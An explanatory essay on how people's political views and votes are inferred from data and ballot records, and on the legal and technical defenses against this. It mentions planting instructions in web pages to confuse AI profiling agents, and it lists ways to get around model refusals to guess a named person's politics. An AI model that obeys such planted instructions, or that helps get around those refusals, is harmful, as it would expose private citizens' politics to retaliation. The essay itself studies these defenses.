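Location is the one political trace that American law has begun to restrict. Most of the state laws treat a location as precise if it places someone within about 1,750 or 1,850 feet. Maryland has banned the sale of sensitive data, including precise location, since October 2025, and Oregon has banned the sale of precise location data since January 2026. A ban limits sales more than a consent rule does, because people click through requests for consent without reading them. But a circle with a radius of 1,750 feet covers about a third of a square mile. In a city, a location just too imprecise for these laws to cover could still identify someone's neighborhood and how it voted, though not whether she attended a rally in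 a particular hall.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has brought cases against brokers one at a time. Its first order against a broker of this kind, announced in January 2024, bans X-Mode from selling data about visits to sensitive places, such as clinics, churches and union offices. X-Mode must also try to prevent its customers from linking phones to political demonstrations or working out where people live.

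Two cases in December 2024 dealt more directly with politics. The FTC accused Gravy Analytics of selling information it had inferred from people's movements, including their political activities. It also barred Mobilewalla, which had analysed the phones at the George Floyd protests, from using or selling data about visits to sensitive locations, which in this order include political gatherings. Mobilewalla had also been keeping data about people from automated online advertising auctions, even those it lost, and may now collect such data only to take part in the auctions.

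These orders were settlements, so no court has tested the legal theory behind them. Each binds only the company it names, and a competitor can continue the same practices until the FTC acts against it, though its lawyers will know about the orders. They would have stopped Mary's landlord only if he had tried to buy location data from one of these brokers. An order against selling data on church visits could have mattered at St. John's, where a landlord who wanted to measure his tenants' devotion might have found a record of their church attendance more useful than their votes.

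### Punishing people for a vote

American law does little to prevent guesses about Mary's politics, so her protection depends mostly on laws about what the landlord does with them. Several of these laws forbid punishing people for their politics, but each covers only some employers, landlords or acts.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it forbids | Mary's landlord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Housing Act | Most landlords | Discrimination by religion, race, sex and other traits, but not politics | Covered, because he evicted her over her faith |
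| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Everyone | Intimidating, threatening or coercing a person for voting | Possibly covered |
| D.C. Human Rights Act | Employers and landlords in Washington, D.C. | Discrimination by party affiliation, among other traits | Not covered, since a referendum vote isn't a party |
| California Labor Code | Employers in California | Controlling employees' politics or using their jobs to coerce them | Not covered, since he isn't her employer |
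| First Amendment | Government | Punishing most public employees for their political beliefs | Not covered, since he is a private citizen |

The law that best fits Mary's case is the Fair Housing Act, which forbids religious discrimination but doesn't cover political views. Her landlord took a vote for same-sex marriage as evidence that she wasn't a devout Catholic, and evicting her for that reason looks like religious discrimination. The Act lets religious organizations favor their own members in noncommercial housing, but this exemption doesn't cover a private landlord renting for profit. If he had evicted her for being a Democrat, she would have had no claim under the Act, and probably none under state or local housing law in most of the country.

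Federal law has stopped landlords from punishing voters before. Around 1960, landowners in Haywood County, Tennessee, began evicting Black sharecroppers who had registered to vote. The Justice Department sued under the Civil Rights Act of 1957, and in 1961 a federal appeals court ordered the landowners to stop evictions meant to interfere with voting. They had a list of who had registered and barely hid their purpose, while Mary's landlord would deny his. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 also less clearly covers a landlord who objects only to how a tenant voted and tells nobody about it, since a secret punishment doesn't intimidate other voters.

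Workers are somewhat better protected than tenants. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, estimated in 2012 that about half of Americans live in places where some law protects private employees' political speech or activity. These laws vary widely, and New York's protection for campaigning outside working hours may not help someone whose boss has merely guessed her vote. In parts of Europe, the same rule covers work and housing. France, for example, forbids both employers and landlords to discriminate by political opinion.

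The US Supreme Court also considered a wrong guess, in *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016). A New Jersey police officer picked up a campaign sign for his bedridden mother, and his superiors demoted him because they assumed he supported the candidate, who was challenging the mayor. The city argued that it couldn't have violated his freedom of speech because he hadn't been saying anything. The court ruled for the officer by six votes to two, holding that the employer's motive was what counted. Austria's courts reached the same conclusion about data for similar reasons, but the American rule protects only public employees, and only after they have been punished.

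Mary might also be able to use the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which binds companies that supply reports on people for decisions about jobs, credit or housing, and those who use the reports. A landlord who turns someone down because of such a report must say so and name the company, and the person can then dispute mistakes. If the Act covered the report on Mary, she should have been told about it, and Anna could have challenged hers. It's doubtful that the Act applies, since many data brokers maintain that their products aren't reports of this kind. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in December 2024 to bring more data brokers under the Act, but withdrew the proposal in May 2025. Even if the Act applied, a landlord who hides his reason for an eviction would hide the report as well.

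### Who may see the ballots

An employer who doesn't trust a guess could look for the record of the ballot itself, but an Arizona court has closed such records to the public. After the 2024 election, a plaintiff named Hudson asked Maricopa County for its cast vote records, and the county refused. State law requires officials to protect "electronic data from" ballots against access and copying, at least as strictly as they protect paper ballots. Snell & Wilmer's *Arizona Court of Appeals Affirms Denial of Public Records Request* (2026) reports that the court upheld the refusal in *Hudson v. Heap*. The court rejected the argument that the protection ends with the election, and held that a county may refuse even if it has released such records before.

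Maricopa County had done that after both the 2020 and 2022 elections. The ruling protects the small share of voters whose choices could be exposed by such records, as Kuriwaki and colleagues found, but it also ends a useful check on elections. Local analysts had used the records to show that Donald Trump lost the state in 2020, and Kari Lake the governorship in 2022, because some Republicans split their tickets. When Lake lost again in 2024 and skeptics alleged fraud, the analysts couldn't get the data, according to Votebeat's *Arizona counties block access to cast vote records*.

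It's unclear whether the legislature meant the law to cover cast vote records. Arizona passed it in 2017, and its sponsor said the aim was to prevent people from manipulating digital images of ballots. An activist group, Audit USA, argued that nobody had mentioned cast vote records. But the same appeals court had already ruled in 2023 that the public can't request the images (JD Supra), and a cast vote record contains the same choices in a form that is easier to search. The court would have had trouble explaining why the public could request the records but not the images.

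By early 2025, Pennsylvania's courts had ruled that the cast vote record was not public but that images of mail ballots were. The distinction is odd, because anyone with enough time and images can type up a cast vote record from the images.

In 2024 a conservative news site published what it said was the primary ballot of Matt Rinaldi, a former chair of the Texas Republican Party. The ballot had a vote for Ron DeSantis, although Rinaldi had publicly endorsed Trump. Rinaldi has not confirmed that it was his. If it was, a model trained on his public statements would have predicted his vote incorrectly. Texas then tightened its rules, telling election officials to black out far more before releasing records.

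*Hudson v. Heap* binds election officials, and wouldn't have affected Mary's landlord, who never asked for a ballot record. It also leaves open the simplest way to work out someone's vote from election records, because Arizona counties still publish results by precinct. Votebeat found two small precincts in the November 2024 results where everyone had chosen the same candidate, and in one of them only four people had voted for president.

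## Technical defenses for traces and for ballots

A voter who doubts that the law will protect her can try to make her digital traces reveal less about her politics, and election officials can make ballots and published results reveal less about individual votes. These defenses protect against different observers, and neither strengthens the other.

### Hiding the likes behind a prediction

A model may use hundreds of a person's Facebook likes, but a few usually have most of the effect on its prediction. Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, proposed letting users find those few and hide them from the model, which they called cloaking. They rebuilt the model from the 2013 study of likes, using data from the same app, and assumed that an advertiser would target the 10% of users with the highest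 scores for a trait. For each of those users, they removed the like that raised the score most, then the next, until the user dropped out of the top 10%.

The average user had to hide between eight and nine of about 262 likes to avoid being labeled a "Democrat". With naive Bayes, another common model, the number rose to 65. Naive Bayes treats every like as separate evidence. If someone likes three pages about the same senator, the model counts what is really one clue three times, so she has to hide all three likes. Naive Bayes was only slightly less accurate than the original model, so a firm could switch to it to make cloaking harder without losing much accuracy.

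Dropping out of the top 10% is also a weak test of privacy. About 60% of the people in this part of the data were Democrats, so a user just below the cutoff was still very likely to be one. Cloaking hides her from an advertiser who pays to reach only the top 10%, but a landlord would look at the score itself and could still infer her party.

The protection also wears off as users add new likes. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023) randomly set aside half of each user's likes, cloaked the user, and then restored the missing likes as if they were new. One user, "John", had a score of 0.161 for being a Republican, just above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding his likes for "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A lowered it to 0.140. Once the other likes returned, his score rose to 0.225, above the new cutoff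 of 0.194. The same happened to more than 80% of the people the model would target as Republicans.

Hiding whole groups of related pages worked better. The researchers sorted pages into 50 groups by who liked them, and John's two likes fell into groups about right-wing politics and Christianity. When he hid everything in both groups, including later likes, his score stayed at 0.126. The likes had no dates, so the test depends on people's tastes staying the same.

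Choosing which likes to hide requires knowing the model's weights, and in practice it is the platform that knows them. Facebook could ignore a like when choosing John's ads but leave it on his page, where his landlord could still see it. To hide such likes from his landlord, John would have to unlike the pages himself and guess which ones affect the model's prediction.

### Adding misleading signals

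A user can also keep her real likes and add false ones. Suppose her real likes make the odds 9 to 1 that she is a Democrat. If she then likes three unrelated pages that are each twice as popular with Republicans as with Democrats, the odds fall to 9 to 8, which is close to even.

*AI versus AI for democracy* (Auliya, Kudina and colleagues, 2024) proposes having software do something similar, by making small changes to people's social media data that cause political profiling to fail. The proposal is conceptual, and profilers could respond to a working version by retraining their models. If many Democrats added the same decoys, those pages would no longer be more popular with Republicans, and a retrained model would stop treating them as evidence. Decoys could also harm the people they are meant to protect, since a Democrat who passes for a Republican may be safe from an employer hostile to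 Democrats but lose her job with one hostile to Republicans.

*Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assesses another defense, planting instructions in one's own web pages to confuse AI agents that collect information. This works only while agents follow instructions they find on the web, which their developers are trying to prevent.

### Rewriting posts

Posts are harder to clean than likes because the clue may be anywhere in the text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 Americans short invented comments, each of which revealed one trait, such as the writer's age, job or birthplace. They told participants the trait and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a language model could no longer infer it. Participants succeeded 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that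 finds and replaces personal details, succeeded at most 24% of the time, counting only the comments where it found something to replace.

People often reworded a comment but left the revealing clue in it. One taxi driver's comment mentioned driving people around. A participant changed this to giving them rides, and the model still guessed the job. ChatGPT removed the driving altogether, and the model failed to guess it. Wang and colleagues examined 124 rewrites, chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures. Paraphrasing worked in 37% of the cases where people used it, and replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%. Adding false or irrelevant information worked in seven cases out of twelve. Because the researchers chose the sample this way, these figures are useful for comparing strategies but overstate how often each one works.

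In newer methods, as *GRASP* (2026) explains, one language model guesses the writer's traits, a second edits out whatever gave them away, and the two take turns. In an example from *AgentStealth* (2025), a writer mentions travelling with her husband. The first edit changed "my husband" to "a partner", but the guessing model still inferred her marital status, and a further edit was needed to hide it. A writer might want to run such a system on her own computer so that no company sees her drafts, but according to *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025), these methods are prone to ruining the text when they run on small local models.

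The traits that Wang and colleagues tested did not include political views, which are probably harder to hide than a job. When someone writes about abortion, the clue is often the opinion itself, so a rewrite that hides the opinion also removes the point of the post. Rewriting is more promising for passing remarks, such as a mention of a church picnic in a post about cars.

One missed post can be enough to reveal a person's party. If three of a woman's posts reveal hers, and each rewrite has an independent 50% chance of hiding it, all three rewrites will work only one time in eight. At the participants' 28% success rate, all three would work about one time in fifty.

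### What is left after cleaning up

Deleting a post doesn't delete copies of it. *Profiling for Pennies* describes cases in which AI search tools still showed profiles of people, including phone numbers, even after those people had deleted the original posts. Universities, employers and clubs also publish pages about people and are often unwilling to remove them. The researchers' agent started with little more than a name and an employer and built profiles from public sources in under ten minutes for less than $3. Over 90% of the facts in the profiles were correct, but that figure covers facts of all kinds, so it doesn't show how well such an agent would guess a vote.

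A voter's friends and relatives can also reveal her politics. Even if she unlikes every politician, her sister may tag her in a photograph from a rally, and a platform can still see that most of her friends follow the same senator. Without any of these traces, five demographic facts would still predict her vote about 64% of the time, so removing traces can at best lower the accuracy to that level.

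It may not even do that, because a clean profile can itself be a clue. Take a firm where 80% of employees support party A and 20% support party B. B's supporters have more reason to hide, so suppose that 40% of them remove every political trace, while only 10% of A's supporters do. For an employee with a clean profile,

$$P(\text{B} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.2}{0.4 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.5$$

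Suppose a boss would put the chance that an employee supports B at 20% without looking at her profile, but puts it at 50% after finding the profile clean. If everybody's profile were clean, he would learn nothing from hers. Hiding all users' likes by default, as X did in 2024, therefore protects a nervous minority better than a setting that only nervous users turn on.

### Whether AI models refuse to guess

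AI companies could also stop their models from inferring how people vote. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". The policy doesn't list those attributes, though political views would normally be among them. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also bar using its models to decide which voter gets which campaign message, but allow campaigns to analyze data for their operations.

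Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions inferring political opinions only in connection with biometric data. Other rules partly cover the practice, including a ban on compiling dossiers to harass or intimidate someone, and Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* rules out profiles based on people's "sensitive characteristics". In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* described a ban on voter and campaign targeting, but the current policy no longer contains that wording. It does require that when AI is used to recommend an eviction, a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the tenant is told about the AI. Mary's landlord probably would not have told her, since he hid his reason.

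A policy stops him only if the model refuses or the company notices. Companies can train a model to refuse quite reliably. OpenAI trained GPT-4o not to guess certain traits from a speaker's voice, and when *The Model Hears You* (2025) asked it directly for the gender of 43 voices, it refused every time. It refused far less often when asked to guess politics from text. In the study of Reddit and Debate.org, Lee and colleagues got a correctly formatted party label for 96–97% of the texts, so the model can have refused at most 3–4% of the time, and some of those failures were probably formatting errors. The prompts asked about unnamed writers, and the model might have refused more often if they had been named.

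Models can also refuse requests unevenly. When Datta and colleagues asked models to edit faces to look gay or straight, the models refused more often if the request used the word "gay". They also refused more often if it mentioned Asian or Hispanic people than if it mentioned Black or white people. Refusal rates also depended on which set of photographs the researchers used.

Nobody seems to have published a test of how often current models refuse to infer a named private citizen's politics. Even a model that always refused would be easy to get around. The landlord could delete Mary's name from her posts before pasting them in, ask for a summary of the writer's values instead, or run an open model on his own computer.

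### Redacting and merging small groups

Election officials decide which records to publish, so they have more control over those records than voters have over their digital traces. The simplest remedy is to redact the records of small groups. Kuriwaki and colleagues calculated how well this would have protected the 3,492 voters whose choices Maricopa County's 2020 ballot records could reveal.

| Groups redacted | Exposed voters protected | Other ballots redacted |
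|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Five voters or fewer | About 2,270 (65%) | About 1,500 |
| Threshold of 31 | All 3,492 | More than 11,000 |

The 1,500 is an estimate from the county's published group sizes. Larger groups are rarely unanimous, so to protect the last third of exposed voters, officials would have to redact many groups whose members voted differently from one another. At the threshold of 31, they would redact about three ballots that were never at risk for each one that was.

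How much redaction limits public checking of results also depends on what officials hide. Laws in Nevada, New Mexico and Florida tell officials to leave out the voting method when a group is below a threshold of five, ten or thirty votes, depending on the state. The votes still count toward the precinct's published total. Many Colorado counties instead remove the choices from the ballot records of groups smaller than ten, so nobody can use those records alone to check who won. Redaction can also fail if officials publish a precinct's total and the results of every group in it except one, because anyone can then find the missing group's results by subtraction.

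Kuriwaki and colleagues suggest a more precise remedy for Maricopa, where 86% of the exposed ballots were provisional or federal-only. Officials could report accepted provisional ballots as ordinary in-person votes, since the public has little need to know which ones were provisional, and report federal-only ballots from the whole county together. This could protect more people than redacting groups of five or fewer, and it would hide only the ballots' labels without hiding any votes.

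Merging precincts has a similar effect. Germany combines any precinct that has fewer than 50 votes with another one. In a 70/30 contest, merging two groups of five voters reduces the average number of votes revealed from 1.7 to 0.28. Merging helps much less where nearly everyone agrees. In a 95/5 contest, the average falls only from 7.7 to 6.0.

Officials who redact results after the count have already seen them, so Kuriwaki and colleagues prefer changes made before an election, such as drawing larger precincts and creating fewer rare ballot styles. If officials never sort the votes into tiny groups, even they can't learn how those groups voted.

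### Random noise and an exact winner

North Carolina adds or subtracts an undisclosed random number in some of its published results. A total of ten votes for one candidate and none for the other then no longer proves that all ten people agreed. Statisticians often protect census and health data in this way, and the strongest version has a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Take a set of voters $D$ and a second set $D'$ that leaves out one of them. For any announcement $m$, the guarantee requires

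$$\frac{\Pr(m \mid D)}{\Pr(m \mid D')} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a number that sets how strict the protection is. Whatever officials announce has to be nearly as likely without any one person's vote as with it, so that nobody can learn much about that person from the announcement.

Announcing the correct result of an election sometimes breaks this rule. If A beats B by 501 votes to 500, officials must announce that A won. Without one of A's voters, the result would be a tie, and they must not announce that A won. The probability of that announcement is 1 with the voter and 0 without, so the ratio is infinite and no value of $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Officials could satisfy the rule only by sometimes announcing the wrong result. North Carolina's election board warns that the candidate who leads in its altered figures may not be the certified winner.

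Newer methods can keep the overall totals exact and add noise only to the results for smaller units. Kuriwaki and colleagues note that the methods are complex and that no election office uses them yet. They would also make it harder for outsiders to check the count, which is the main reason for publishing detailed results. If a precinct's published figure differed from the tally at the polling place, a skeptic couldn't tell whether the cause was noise or fraud.

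### Shuffling ballots properly

Georgia's problem was the predictable numbers on its ballot records, which adding noise or redacting small groups wouldn't have fixed. A proper shuffle takes its randomness from an unpredictable source, makes every order equally likely, and keeps no record of the original order. Someone who knows when a person voted then can't use that to work out which ballot is theirs.

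Scrambling the records just before publication, as Georgia's officials planned, hides their original order only from outsiders. A scanner that never stores the order also protects voters from the election office. Neither method protects a voter who is the only one in her group, so officials would still have to merge that group with others.

### Fake credentials for coerced voters

All of these measures depend on the voter marking her ballot alone. Someone who votes online or by mail may have a husband or a vote buyer watching. In 2005 the cryptographers Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson proposed an online voting system for this situation.

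Each voter privately receives a secret code, called a credential, when she registers. She can also make up fake ones that look just like it. If a vote buyer demands to watch, she can vote for his candidate with a fake credential, and the system will appear to accept the ballot. Later, when she is alone, she can vote for her own choice with the real one. Before the count, several servers shuffle the encrypted ballots and compare their encrypted credentials with the official list, which is also encrypted. They discard the ballots with fake credentials without revealing whose they were.

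The buyer sees the same thing whether Nadia complies or defects. In the earlier formula, she passes his check with the same probability either way, so no payment is large enough to make complying worthwhile. The system also hides whether she voted, which defeats a threat meant to keep her from voting. That advantage would disappear if officials published a list of who had voted, as American states do.

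The design works only if Nadia can register in private and have at least a few minutes alone before the polls close. She also has to keep her real credential safe and type it correctly. If she mistypes it, the servers discard her vote without telling her, because a system that warned her would also warn a buyer using a fake credential. Estonia uses a simpler method for its online elections, in which people can vote again and only the last online vote counts. A coercer can defeat that by watching the voter until online voting ends or by taking their identity card.

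### Why a perfect voting system can't stop a guess

Suppose that all of this worked, and that nothing in an election's records depended on how Mary voted. Let $E$ stand for everything an observer can learn from those records. His probability that she voted for same-sex marriage is then

$$P(\text{for} \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid \text{for})\,P(\text{for})}{P(E \mid \text{for})\,P(\text{for}) + P(E \mid \text{against})\,P(\text{against})}$$

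Because the records would look the same however Mary voted, $P(E \mid \text{for})$ equals $P(E \mid \text{against})$. The two terms cancel, leaving the landlord with $P(\text{for})$, the probability he started with. If the data company put that probability at 92% before the count, it is still 92% afterward. Fake credentials wouldn't have helped Mary either, since the landlord never watched her vote or asked her for proof.

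Election offices do, however, supply the voter file, which is one of the inputs to such guesses. Kuriwaki and colleagues point out that limiting what the file contains would also make it much harder to link names to ballots. But they doubt that legislators would agree, because parties depend on the file.
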